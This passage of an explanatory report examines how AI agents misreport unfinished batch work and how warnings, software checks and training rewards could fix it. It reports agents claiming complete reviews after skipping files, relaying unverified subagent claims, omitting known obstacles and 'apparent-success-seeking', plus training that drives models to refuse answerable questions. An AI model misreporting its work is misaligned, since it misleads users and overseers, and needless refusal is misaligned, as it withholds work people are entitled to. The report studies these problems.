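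The value of a warning policy therefore depends heavily on how well the model can tell which batches will fail. If it can't tell, a warning on every batch is of little use, and the developer would do better to measure the model's capacity or have it report what it finished. The students' behaviour may also be too pessimistic a guide, because a model, unlike an alarm, can explain why it is giving a warning. A user who sees that the reason is good may act on the warning despite earlier false alarms.

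### What developers ask of their models

In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to do its best on whatever part of a task it helps with, or to make clear where it is falling short. Anthropic considers it a form of deception for Claude to do deliberately poor work and present it as its best. An agent that claims a complete review when it knows it skipped 59 files clearly violates this norm.

It is less clear what the norm requires when a model hasn't noticed its limit. Claude can't disclose a shortfall it doesn't know about, and a model that mislabels forty reviews by mistake isn't deliberately doing poor work. Other parts of the constitution help somewhat. They ask for calibrated uncertainty, and the standards for professional work include being honest about what Claude did and didn't do and knowing the limits of its expertise. There is good evidence that language models make more mistakes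 on long lists, so a model that reports a total for 500 reviews with complete confidence could fall short of these standards even if it doesn't know of any particular error.

The model arguably has a duty to check. We wouldn't accept ignorance as an excuse from a clerk who reported that all 500 forms were complete without counting them, and a model with tools can count its labels just as easily. It is much harder for a model to discover that its accuracy has dropped from 99% to 95%, and no written norm can give it that ability.

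OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), its public description of how it wants its models to behave, says that a model that can't fulfil an instruction should say so and then follow the remaining instructions, or refuse if there is no way to proceed. This suits a request with one impossible part. It is harder to apply to labelling 500 reviews, because the model can label every one but will probably get too many wrong. The same version notes that ChatGPT cuts material from conversations that grow too long and that the user may not know this, but the note appears in a list of definitions, not in an instruction to tell the user.

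Later versions of the Model Spec come closer to addressing this problem. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". In October it reorganised the document around five values, explaining in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. One value is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is care, which includes doing work people can rely on. The honesty value rules out falsely claiming to have read 240 proofs. It also covers doubts about handling a long list, but, as with Anthropic's norms, only if the model has those doubts.

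The October version also bears on what should happen after a warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reads it as saying that the model should warn people who are about to make a mistake but let them make it. For a batch, that means explaining the risk and then labelling all 500 reviews if the user still wants that. A model that quietly samples 200 reviews, on the assumption that an estimate is good enough, takes that decision away from the user. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Deciding whether a 10% risk of failure justifies interrupting someone is one such case.

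OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that context can override the company's defaults on style, but only an explicit instruction can override its defaults on truthfulness. On that basis, a request for only a list of labels shouldn't stop the model from saying that seventy are missing. Developers can make this easier by including a field for unfinished items in the format.

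OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target that its models don't yet fully meet, and results from OverclaimBench support that. Truthfulness was already one of the Spec's defaults when the GPT-5.6 models came out in July 2026, but at least 90% of their incomplete runs in the benchmark ended in a misleading report.

### Choosing a form of warning

A warning can take several forms, which differ in what they cost and what the user can do with them.

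| Form | What the user can do next | Main drawback | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague caveat | Check everything or ignore it | Doesn't distinguish good results from bad | Rarely |
| Advance warning with a proposed batch size | Choose smaller batches or accept the risk | Depends on a good estimate of capacity | The model probably can't do the whole batch reliably |
| Partial result with the unfinished items listed | Use the finished part and request the rest | Users may treat the part as the whole | The model stopped early or ran out of space |
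| Refusal | Find another method | Leaves the user with nothing | A partial or unreliable answer would be useless or harmful |

A vague caveat is tempting because it is easy to write. In *MExAS*, GPT-6.1-Sol left a "partly unverified" note after seeing hardly any of the documents. The note would have been just as true if the model had seen 95% of them.

A warning saves the most effort when it comes before the work starts, because the user hasn't yet waited for a result or relied on it. The model should propose a batch size only if someone has measured its accuracy at that size or it has other good grounds for the proposal. If nobody is there to reply, the model can proceed in smaller batches and explain this in its report.

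A partial result with a list of unfinished items requires the least self-knowledge, because the agent can compile it from the record of its work. The agent should make clear that the result covers only part of the batch, and it shouldn't assume the result holds for the remaining items, which may be quite different if the list is sorted.

Refusal is appropriate less often, and it probably lowered GPT-5.2's score in *Oolong*. Refusing makes more sense when the batch can't be divided and errors would do real harm. Suppose a teacher wants 400 essays ranked to award one scholarship. Ranking them in groups of fifty would give eight separate rankings, and an unreliable ranking of all 400 could send the money to the wrong student. The model could decline to rank all 400 and offer to pick out the strongest essays in each group for the teacher to compare.

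### A good and a poor warning

Suppose a shop owner pastes in 400 customer comments and asks which of them are complaints. The model's developer has tested it on similar comments and found that it labels 98% correctly in lists of 100 and 93% in lists of 400. (These figures are invented.) A poor warning would be:

> Please note that this is a large request and I may make mistakes. For best results, review any important information carefully.

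This is true of almost any large request, so the owner learns nothing about this one. The only advice is to review the important comments, and the owner wanted the model's help to find out which ones those were. A better warning would be:

> I can label all 400 comments at once, but about 28 labels would probably be wrong, based on tests with similar lists. If you send them as four requests of 100, I'd expect about 8 wrong labels. Would you like to do that, or should I label all 400 now and mark the ones I'm unsure about?

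The owner can now decide whether avoiding about 20 extra errors is worth a few minutes of copying and pasting. The warning doesn't imply that smaller batches will be free of mistakes. Without test results, the model should leave out the numbers and warn only that accuracy often falls on long lists, by an amount that hasn't been measured for this task. Invented figures would be worse than none, because the owner would rely on them.

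The wording has to change if the model could have labelled all 400 comments well but stopped after 180. It should then say that it has labelled comments 1 to 180, has not read 181 to 400, and can continue now. It shouldn't blame the length of the list. It should put this statement next to the number of complaints, so that nobody copies the number into a report without it.

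## Can splitting the work or checking it in software replace a warning?

For many batches, splitting can replace the advance warning. The shop owner with 400 comments had to choose between sending one request and sending four. A capable system could divide the list without asking, label each part in a separate request and combine the results, perhaps in less than a minute. The owner wants to know which comments are complaints and has no reason to care how many requests that takes.

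The view that a warning about batch size is a sign of unfinished software is mostly right for items that the model can judge separately. But splitting leaves some errors in place, and a system that splits the work can still hide the parts it missed.

### Labelling 400 comments in parts

The splitting should happen outside the model. When Chen and colleagues told models to work in groups within a single request, it did not reliably help. A program could handle the 400 comments as follows:

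1. **Choose a part size from measured accuracy.** Suppose the owner needs 97% of the labels to be right. In the invented test results, the model reached 98% in lists of 100 and 93% in lists of 400, so the program uses parts of 100.
2. **Give each comment an identifier, which the model must return with its label.** Without identifiers, one omission can spoil many labels. If the model skips comment 37 in a list of 100 and returns 99 bare labels, the next 63 labels all end up beside the wrong comments.
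3. **Send each part in a new session.** The model then can't see mistakes it made in earlier parts, which made some models err more in Sinha and colleagues' experiments.
4. **Compare the identifiers that came back with those sent.** This finds missing, repeated and invented comments. The program can also reject labels outside the allowed set and answers that hit the length limit.
5. **Send the missing comments again.** If 5% went missing at random each time, 20 would be missing after the first attempt and one after the second. Some failures will repeat, for instance if the model declines to label an abusive comment, so the program should stop after a few attempts and list whatever is left.
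6. **Count the complaints in code.** This removes the errors models make when they add up their own labels.

None of these steps finds a wrong label. A model that returned all 400 identifiers with "not a complaint" beside each one would pass every check. Even if everything goes well, about 8 of the 400 labels will be wrong, and the finished table won't show which ones.

### Looking for wrong labels

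Software can look for wrong labels by repeating the work in a different order. In *BatchPrompt*, Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues (2024) shuffled each batch several times and took the majority answer for each item. With 64 yes-or-no questions in a prompt, GPT-4 got 72.8% right in one pass and 86.3% with nine passes, compared with 90.6% when it answered them one at a time. GPT-4 is now very old, but the reason for the improvement probably still holds. Voting can correct mistakes that depend on an item's position or neighbours, but not those the model makes every time.

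Nine passes can use more tokens than asking each question separately. To save tokens, Lin and colleagues dropped a question from later rounds once the model had given the same answer twice in a row with a confident rating each time. About 80% of the questions needed only two rounds. The shop owner could use two passes more simply, by marking every comment whose label changed and reading those comments first. Some of the unchanged labels would also be wrong.

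The program could also mix in comments that the owner has already labelled. If the model were mislabelling 7% of comments, 50 of these test comments would reveal at least one error 97% of the time. They would add about an eighth to the work and give the owner a rough idea of how many of the other 400 labels are wrong, but not which ones.

### How large should the parts be?

In *Low-Latency Semantic Processing with Optimal Prompt-Level Batching*, Qu, Madden and Li (2026) measured how the number of documents in a prompt affects speed and accuracy. They ran five models on five tasks, including judging film reviews, detecting irony in tweets and extracting 41 kinds of information from contracts. They tried up to 100 short documents or 10 contracts per prompt and found no meaningful loss of accuracy on any task.

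This is compatible with the slight decline that Chen and colleagues saw at these sizes, because they required an exact total, whereas Qu and colleagues mostly scored documents individually. With 100 documents per task, a fall from 90% to 87% would mean only three more errors, which could easily be chance. Batches of 100 are not safe for every model, since some Qwen3 models lost accuracy at much smaller sizes.

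Speed turned out to depend mainly on the number of requests. Each one carried a fixed delay of roughly 0.3 to 1.7 seconds, for things like queuing and network traffic. If *D* documents go out in parts of *b*, one part after another, the total time is approximately

*T* = ⌈*D*/*b*⌉*c* + *r*,

where *c* is the fixed delay per request and *r* is the time needed to read all the documents and write all the answers. The brackets mean rounding up. Since *r* hardly depends on *b*, larger parts are faster, but the gain shrinks quickly. Adding one more document to each part saves about *c*/*b*² seconds per document in the batch. Qu and colleagues stop when this saving falls to 0.02 seconds, which gives

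*b* = √(*c*/0.02).

With a delay of one second, *b* is about 7. The recommended default is 8, which achieved a median of 89% of the possible time saving across the models and tasks tested.

So a developer has little reason to work near the limit of a model's capacity. The table applies the same reasoning to the 400 comments, assuming 136 tokens per comment, 500 tokens of instructions per request and 10 tokens for each label with its identifier. The times use the speeds that Qu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 on film reviews. The costs use the prices of OpenAI's newer model for everyday work, GPT-6.2 Sol, which are $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*).

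| Comments per request | Requests | Time, one request after another | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 41 seconds | $0.15 |
| 100 | 4 | 44 seconds | $0.15 |
| 8 | 50 | 84 seconds | $0.20 |
| 1 | 400 | 6.5 minutes | $0.55 |

Running several requests at once would shorten the longer times. Qu and colleagues had switched off reasoning, which would add to both columns. At 200 tokens of reasoning per comment, the cost would rise by $0.80 regardless of part size. These costs are still too small to excuse a silent failure here. If reading the warning and sending four requests by hand takes the owner five minutes, that time is worth more than the extra tokens.

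### Tasks that don't divide

Splitting works badly when the answer depends on comparing items. Suppose the shop owner wants to find comments that describe the same incident. 400 comments make 79,800 possible pairs, but four separate parts of 100 contain only 19,800 of them. The model would miss any matches among the remaining pairs, which are about three quarters of the total.

The program can fix this by making the parts overlap. It could divide the comments into eight blocks of 50 and send every combination of two blocks, which takes 28 requests of 100 comments. Every pair then appears in at least one request, but the model reads each comment seven times. With 4,000 comments, the same method takes 3,160 requests and 79 readings of each comment. A search that uses less compute could first pick out likely matches, but it might miss some.

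Other tasks are harder to divide. A model asked to invent categories for the comments may produce four different sets if they are split into four parts, and it can't detect a contradiction between three contracts in a part that contains only two of them. Database researchers make a similar distinction. According to Qu and colleagues, LOTUS, a system that runs language models over collections of text, normally sends one document per prompt and puts several together only for operations such as ranking, summarising across records and matching records.

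For such tasks, the system may have to choose between one batch that is too large and several parts that can't give a full answer. A warning is still useful because the user may prefer to narrow the question. If a model in a plain chat has only one reply and no tool for starting new sessions, it has a similar problem even when the items are independent.

### When an agent divides the work

Agents can already split a job among subagents. Smyth and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on the five file-review tasks in OverclaimBench to test whether this makes the agents' reports more reliable. In half of the 1,200 runs, they prompted the agent to use subagents for substantial parts of the review and to combine the subagents' findings itself. In the other half, they prompted it to do everything itself. Each of the six models ran 20 times per task under each instruction, and all six followed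 the instructions.

Delegating to subagents made the reviews more thorough. Agents touched an average of 97.3% of the files with subagents and 86.9% without. They also reported 69.6% of the planted defects, up from 49.9%, even though finding some defects required combining evidence from several files. But the reports on incomplete reviews did not improve.

| Model (100 runs per condition) | Incomplete reviews, no subagents | Incomplete reviews, with subagents | Misleading share of incomplete reviews, no subagents | Misleading share of incomplete reviews, with subagents |
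|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74 | 57 | 61% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 6 | 75% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 | 22 | 65% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 61 | 22 | 95% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 75 | 64 | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 47 | 24 | 96% | 100% |

With subagents, each model either claimed its review was complete or did not mention the gap in 83% to 100% of its incomplete reviews. The Opus 5 figure comes from only six reviews, but the increase across the three Claude models combined is too large to be due to chance.

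Users were still better off overall with subagents. Misleading reports fell from 276 of 600 runs to 183 because so many more reviews were complete, although Sonnet 5's rose from 45 to 48. Based on the averages, incomplete reviews also missed fewer files, about 8% with subagents compared with about 23% without them. Agents probably overlook small gaps more easily, which may explain part of the rise in the misleading share.

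Delegation can also hide skipped work from the main agent, which may receive a subagent's summary without the record of which files the subagent opened. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement, in its documentation for Opus 5, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A subagent that skips ten files and reports success can therefore cause a false report even if the main agent is careful with its own work.

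Some of the thoroughness may come from the prompt's wording. In the main benchmark, the prompt let the models choose whether to use subagents. Opus 5 and the three GPT-5.6 models never used them, and they touched every file in 120 of 400 runs. When the prompt told these models to do all of the work themselves, they touched every file in 189 of 400 runs. This is weak evidence because the two sets of runs were separate, but an explicit reminder to do all the work seems worth including.

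### Measuring before claiming success

The agents in OverclaimBench never saw a list of the files they had left untouched. An agent might report more accurately if it had to look at such a list before finishing. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tested a similar rule on a different kind of work. Four models wrote code to design mechanical parts, such as flanges and brackets, from a description. Software then built each part and measured it exactly.

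An attempt counted as a silent failure if the agent said it was done and the part was a valid solid but failed at least one requirement. Each model attempted 13 designs three times under each condition. When the models couldn't revise their code and had no measurements, 22 of 156 attempts (14.1%) were silent failures. In a second condition, the agents could revise their code, and the software rejected any claim of completion until the agent had seen measurements of its final version. Silent failures fell to 5 of 156 (3.2%).

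The software reported measurements but did not indicate whether they matched the description. If the description called for a hole 30 mm deep and the software reported a depth of 15 mm, the agent had to notice the difference.

The researchers reran the second condition with the same feedback but without the rule, to separate the rule's effect from that of the measurements. An agent could now submit new code and declare success in the same message, before seeing any measurements of that code.

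| Condition (156 attempts each) | Silent failures | Claims of success that were correct | Attempts that met every requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no measurements | 22 | 64% | 64% |
| Measurements, no rule about claims | 14 | 68% | 64% |
| Measurements required before a claim | 5 | 96% | 78% |

Rodrigues and colleagues credit the rule with most of the improvement. The table supports this, since access to measurements did not raise the number of correct parts until the agents had to look at the measurements before stopping. But the rule works by ensuring that the agent sees feedback on the final version, so it would be useless without that feedback.

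The evidence that the rule makes claims more accurate is stronger than the evidence that it reduces silent failures. The share of correct claims rose from 68% to 96% with the rule, which is very unlikely to be chance, though it includes claims about code that never produced a valid part, which a user would notice. Silent failures fell from 14 to 5, a difference that narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.056), and one of the four models did slightly worse with the rule. For two of the models, the runs without the rule also came three months after the runs with it.

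Under the rule, agents read about 13 times as many tokens as in a single attempt and wrote about twice as many. At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices, this raised the cost per part from roughly one cent to two.

Software could reject an agent's final report on a batch until the agent had received a list of unfinished items. The evidence from part design suggests this would help, but it would not force the agent to tell the user. In one run, an agent saw that a hole was half the required length and mentioned this in its final reply, but still declared the part done with 60% confidence. The researchers counted this as a silent failure, though a user who read the reply would have learned of the problem. It would be safer for the software to attach the list to the report.

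Software also can't check most labels the way it can measure the depth of a hole. For example, it can't measure whether a sarcastic comment is a complaint.

Written instructions take less work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to Codex substantially reduced these omissions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which calls these "known obstacles", so the models had noticed the problems but not mentioned them.

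Such instructions don't always work, as the misleading reports in OverclaimBench show. But an instruction to list every missing file may work better than that benchmark's general request to describe the scope. Developers who use the models outside Codex would also need to add their own instructions.

### Shortfalls that only the model can report

Software can report anything that leaves a countable trace. Reporting anything else depends on what the model detected and how it interpreted the task.

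| Shortfall | What software can report | What only the model can add |
|---|---|---|
| Missing items | Which identifiers did not come back | Why it skipped them, if it had a reason |
| Unopened files | A list taken from the agent's record | Why it thought they were unimportant |
| Wrong labels | The number to expect, based on tests | Which comments seemed ambiguous as it read them |
| A substitute method, such as sampling | How much of the text the agent received | How it decided about the items it did not read |
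| An unclear instruction | Usually nothing | Which meaning it chose |

Users can do without some of the explanations in the last column. If 20 comments are missing, a list of their identifiers is enough to finish the job, and a program will produce that list more reliably than a model will. Developers should therefore not rely on the model's honesty for this kind of reporting. The problem is more serious when the model substitutes another method. In *MExAS*, software could have shown that an agent had received only a small part of a collection, but the user would also need to know what rule the agent had applied to the rest.

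Work is hardest to check in software when the instructions are unclear. The description of one mechanical part, an L-shaped bracket, allowed two readings of its depth, 40 mm or 48 mm. The software accepted only the first, and this design accounted for 13 of the 31 silent failures in the main results. An engineer who checked the parts without seeing the software's verdicts read the description the other way and accepted nine of those 13. Exact measurement could not settle which depth the customer wanted, but the agent could have stated which one it had assumed. The shop owner's request has the same weakness if a comment reads "Delivery took three weeks, but I love the lamp", which may or may not count as a complaint. A program can confirm that the comment has a label, but only the model can flag that label as uncertain.

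## How can a model be trained to give the warning?

Developers can train a model to admit failure by rewarding an admission more than a wrong answer. This has worked well on number puzzles when the training included enough admissions to reward. Batches need a different reward, because a batch that fails as a whole may still have 99% of its items right.

### Why ordinary training may discourage warnings

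Developers often score models on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. An attempt with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so attempting an answer never lowers the expected score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares two hypothetical models that are identical except that one admits uncertainty and the other guesses. The model that guesses scores higher under this system, which most of the tests developers use to compare models follow.

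The same scoring favours invented labels in a batch. Suppose a model has read 220 of 500 film reviews, and half are positive. It gets no points for the other 280 if it leaves them blank, but about 140 if it makes up labels.

Unlike an exam, much of the work that agents do has no answer key, so a person or another model grades it, sometimes from the final report alone. A grader that sees only the report can't tell a complete review from a false claim of one, and may mark down a report that admits gaps. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI said that its o3 model made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

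In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt proposes a broader account called "apparent-success-seeking". Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 often stopped early on large tasks and reported them as finished, and that Opus 4.6 did this less. The skipped parts were typically hard to do and hard to check. When Greenblatt asked whether the model had completed the full instructions, it usually said at once that it had not. Greenblatt suspects the cause is a collection of habits that made work look good during training, not a deliberate plan to deceive, and mainly blames the way developers grade work that is hard to check. Greenblatt calls this account speculative, and it rests mostly on one person's use of two models, often on unusually difficult tasks.

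Smyth and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the overclaims in OverclaimBench, but they tested neither. One is specification gaming, in which a model learns to produce whatever earns the reward, here a convincing report, instead of what the developer wanted. The other is goal misgeneralization. If the training tasks were so short that models always did the work they reported, then finishing and claiming to finish earned the same rewards. A model could have learned either goal, and the difference would show only later, on jobs tedious enough that it might stop early.

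These explanations call for different remedies. If graders have been rewarding false claims, developers should let the graders compare each report with the record of the agent's actions. If the training tasks were too easy, developers would need to add jobs that agents often leave unfinished, because better grading of the same tasks would change little. A developer who doesn't know which explanation is right can do both.

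### Training a model to give up on puzzles

*Knowing When to Quit* introduces a training method, capability-aligned reinforcement learning (CaRL). Its main test is Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine a set of numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The puzzle gets harder as the set grows, and a program can check any answer.

Before any training, the researchers gave five models puzzles with three to eight numbers. With ordinary prompts, the models almost never refused. The researchers then encouraged refusals in the prompt and compared Qwen3-32B's choices with its ability, counting a puzzle as solvable if the model got it right in more than half of repeated attempts. In 20% of cases, the model attempted a puzzle it could not reliably solve, and in 3.4% it refused one it could. On hard puzzles, it refused less than 30% of those beyond its ability and about 10% of those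 within it.

CaRL trains a model in repeated rounds:

1. The model attempts each puzzle 16 times.
2. A program gives each attempt +1 if it is correct, 0 if it is a clear refusal and −1 if it is wrong.
3. For every wrong attempt, the researchers create a second version that ends in a refusal. They keep the reasoning, remove the final answer, insert an apology for not solving the problem, and have the model summarise how far it got. This version scores 0.
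4. The training makes attempts that scored above the average for their puzzle more likely, and those that scored below it less likely.

Rewarding refusals has no effect on a model that never refuses, so the third step adds rewritten versions, which provide a higher-scoring refusal for every failure.

The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on Countdown, then tested them on new Countdown puzzles and on Sudoku, which the training did not include. They report a "futile rate", the share of failures in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of refusing. The last column of the table shows wrong answers as a share of all attempts, calculated from the futile rate and accuracy.

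| Model and puzzle | Correct answers, before and after | Futile rate, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Countdown | 59.7%, 61.0% | 65.5%, 7.0% | 26.4%, 2.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, Countdown | 63.3%, 67.3% | 78.6%, 1.0% | 28.9%, 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, Sudoku | 46.9%, 46.3% | 89.4%, 43.0% | 47.5%, 23.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, Sudoku | 50.8%, 44.9% | 80.5%, 36.0% | 39.6%, 19.8% |

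On Countdown, wrong answers almost disappeared and both models solved slightly more puzzles. On Sudoku, wrong answers fell by about half, but the larger model's solve rate also fell by six percentage points. Chance could explain part of that drop because the test had only 100 puzzles. Some of the caution carried over to quite different work. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 59.9% to 58.3%, and the published scores imply that its wrong answers fell from 40% to 23%.

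The rewards alone were not enough for the smaller model. Without the rewritten failures, it still gave a wrong answer in 99% of the cases it failed, compared with 23% for the larger model. The researchers say this is because untrained models never refuse, so there is nothing to reward. But in their main results, the untrained models refused 13.9% and 7.9% of Countdown puzzles, so the smaller model did produce some refusals. A shortage of refusals is probably only part of the reason.

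### How the same rewards can cause too many refusals

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite problem with the same three rewards on factual questions. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 23.0% of the questions correctly and declined 32.5%. After training, it answered 11.9% correctly and declined 83.0%. The same model reached 37.0% correct when it was rewarded only for correct answers, so with the three rewards it was declining many questions it could have learned to answer.

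The different starting points may explain why the rewards had opposite effects. An attempt with probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, and a refusal earns 0. *TIAR* (2026) derives from this that refusal is better whenever *p* is below 50%. On average, attempting gained points for Qwen3-8B, which got most of its Countdown attempts right, and lost points for Qwen2.5-7B, which got most of its factual answers wrong.

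An ideal learner would still treat each question separately, but *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain conditions a real learner drifts towards refusing everything. One condition is that answering every question would lose points on average. Another is that the model's decisions about different questions depend on shared internal quantities, so training it to refuse hard questions also makes it refuse easy ones.

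Such a model has trouble recovering. If *a* is its chance of answering, the strength of the training signal for that choice is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*). This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so the signal is 25 times weaker. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues show that this pull weakens by the same factor. Within ten training steps, the models in their experiments had stopped answering questions they could still solve.

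This suggests that the mix of batch sizes in training matters. A model trained mostly on batches that are too large might start refusing small ones as well, while a model trained almost entirely on easy batches might never learn to refuse.

Developers can't easily correct excess caution by adjusting the reward for refusing. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports a test in which a correct answer scored +1 and a wrong one scored −1. When refusals also scored −1, models answered nearly everything. Raising the refusal score to −0.9 sharply reduced the number of answers, but raising it further, up to 0, made little difference.

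The way many training methods compare answers probably explains this. They score a group of answers to the same question, subtract the group's average from each score, and divide by the standard deviation. If a group has 15 wrong answers and one refusal, the refusal's adjusted score is √15, or about 3.9, whether the developer set the reward for a refusal just above the reward for a wrong answer or far above it.

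The same adjustment can cancel a heavy penalty for errors. If a wrong answer loses *λ* points and a refusal scores zero, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *λ*/(1 + *λ*). With a penalty of 4.5, that is 82%. But Che and colleagues show that once a model refuses nearly every time, the adjusted scores push it to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, whatever the penalty. A developer who set a high penalty to protect a lawyer checking contracts might therefore get a less cautious model than intended.

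Gao and colleagues address this by checking during training whether the model can answer a question. The model loses a point for refusing if at least one answer in a group is correct, and gains a point if none is. An early stage also uses ordinary rewards for some of the questions, so that the model improves its answers before it learns to be cautious. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B answered 42.7% of questions correctly, up from 38.7% before training, and its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 16.7%. The standard three rewards reduced wrong answers further, to 11.5%, but the model then answered only 34.9% of questions correctly.

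### A reward for batches

Unlike a puzzle, which is either solved or not, a batch can be mostly right. A model with 99% accuracy per review has only a 36.6% chance of getting a batch of 100 entirely right. If a developer gave a reward of +1 for a faultless batch, −1 for one with any errors and 0 for a refusal, the expected reward for attempting that batch would be 2 × 0.366 − 1, or about −0.27. The model would learn to refuse every batch of more than 68 reviews, although 99% of its labels would be right.

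Gao and colleagues' rule would err in the other direction. In 16 attempts at the batch of 100, the chance of at least one faultless result is more than 99.9%. The rule would therefore treat the batch as within the model's ability and penalise a refusal, even though almost two in three attempts would fail a user who needs a faultless result.

A better approach would be to score each item +1 for a correct label, 0 if the model lists it as undone, and −1 for a wrong label or if the model leaves it out without saying so. This is a proposal, and the following scores are calculations, not experimental results. They assume 500 reviews, half of them positive, and 99% accuracy on every review the model reads.

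| What the model does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Labels all 500 | 490 |
| Labels 220 and lists the other 280 as undone | 216 |
| Labels 220 and invents labels for the other 280 | 216 |
| Refuses the whole batch and explains why | 0 |
| Labels 220 and does not mention the rest | −64 |

Finishing the work scores highest, and a partial result scores far higher if the model says it is partial. The model also has a reason to leave out individual reviews it is likely to mislabel. Attempting a review that it has only a 40% chance of labelling correctly lowers its score by 0.2 points on average.

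But invented labels score as well as an honest list, because half of the guesses are right. If 60% of the reviews were positive, a model that labeled every unread review "positive" would gain an average of 0.2 points for each and outscore the honest one. To prevent this, the penalty for a wrong label must be high enough that guessing the most common label loses points on average. That means more than 1.5 points if 60% of the reviews are positive, and more than 9 if 90% are. For agents, a grader could instead check the record of which items were opened and count any label for an unopened item as wrong.

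Scoring items separately also wouldn't train a model to warn that a batch is too large. If accuracy falls from 99% in small batches to 95% in a batch of 500, each label still earns 0.9 points on average, so the model can maximize its score by labeling all 500 without a warning, even if the user needs 98% accuracy. To train the model to warn, the developer also has to score a forecast.

### Training the forecast

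*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a method in which a model gives an answer and a numerical confidence, and the reward combines correctness with a Brier score for the confidence. Che and colleagues recommend a similar solution to excess refusals, in which the model always answers and reports its confidence, and the developer later sets the confidence below which the system withholds the answer. Because the model never chooses between answering and refusing during training, it can't get stuck refusing.

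Applied to a batch, the model would state a probability *c* that its result will meet the user's standard. Let *Y* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The model then earns

1 − (*Y* − *c*)².

If the true chance of success is *q*, the average score is highest when *c* equals *q*. The batch of 100 has a 36.6% chance of being faultless, so a forecast of 36.6% scores 0.77 on average and a forecast of 95% scores 0.43. A developer who scored only the forecast would give full marks to a model that did no work and predicted failure, so the reward also needs a point for success. When *c* equals *q*, the total reward averages 1 + *q*², which rises as the work improves.

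Training a model to forecast its results separates the forecast from the decision to warn. CaRL's rewards build in a confidence threshold of 50%, which is far too low for someone who considers a silent failure 20 times as bad as a warning. With a trained forecast, the same model could serve both the film fan and the lawyer, and software could apply a different threshold for each. In Che and colleagues' experiments, training the confidence report improved accuracy and calibration while increasing the share of questions answered. Those experiments used single questions, so it is uncertain how well a model could learn to forecast its results on batches. But models' activations often hold more information about coming errors than their stated confidence does, and such training could draw on that information.

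The developer has to measure the true results. Kale and Dhami (2025) tried to avoid this in *KnowRL* by having a model invent tasks it considered feasible or infeasible and then judge each one eight times. The reward was the share of judgements that agreed with the majority, whether or not the majority was right. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 33.6% to 43.0% on a test of whether its later judgements matched the kind of task it had set out to write. It also improved modestly on an outside test of recognising unanswerable questions, from 56.1 to 63.1 out of 100.

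The models also found ways to earn the reward without learning much, by writing very simple or very complicated tasks or using keywords that made agreement likely. The researchers had to filter these out. For batches, agreement would be a poor reward even without these shortcuts. A model that always judged 2,000 reviews to be feasible would earn the full reward for consistency, even if it failed nearly every time.

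### Training partial answers

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) tests something close to the proposed scoring of individual items. The method trains a model to give only the parts of an answer it is likely to get right. The researchers split the model's answers into separate statements or steps, and a second model with access to a reference answer finds the mistakes. In a biography, the researchers delete each wrong statement. In a mathematical solution, they replace everything from the first wrong step onwards with "Unsure from here". They then train the first model to imitate the edited answers.

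HALT lets developers choose how cautious the model becomes. The researchers collected five draft answers to each question, and training based on a less accurate draft produced a more cautious model. They trained a cautious version of Llama 3 70B on biographies, mathematics, medicine and programming. The share of its statements that were correct rose from 51% with standard training to 87%, but the share of the required content it supplied correctly fell from about 47% to 25%. On these averages, if complete answers needed 100 statements, the model would make about 45 wrong statements with standard training and about 4 with HALT.

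HALT deletes mistakes without a note when statements are independent, like the facts in a biography. The items in a batch are usually independent too, so this training could lead to silent partial failures. For example, a model trained this way on film reviews might return 440 labels and never mention the other 60.

A variant of the method keeps the doubtful parts and marks them "Uncertain", which suits batches much better. The unmarked parts were about as accurate as under the original method, and the answers were almost as complete as with standard training. But the researchers tested the variant only on tasks where they marked everything after the first error. In a batch, trouble with review 37 is no reason to doubt review 38, so the model would have to learn to mark items individually.

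The study's results also suggest that graders could undo such training. When GPT-5 compared answers from a HALT model and the original model, it preferred HALT's biographies 66% of the time, but its answers in the other three subjects only 42% to 45% of the time. The researchers suggest that the judge may have penalised missing content. Using a judge like this to reward the model could train out the caution that HALT had added.

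### Rewarding admissions of failure

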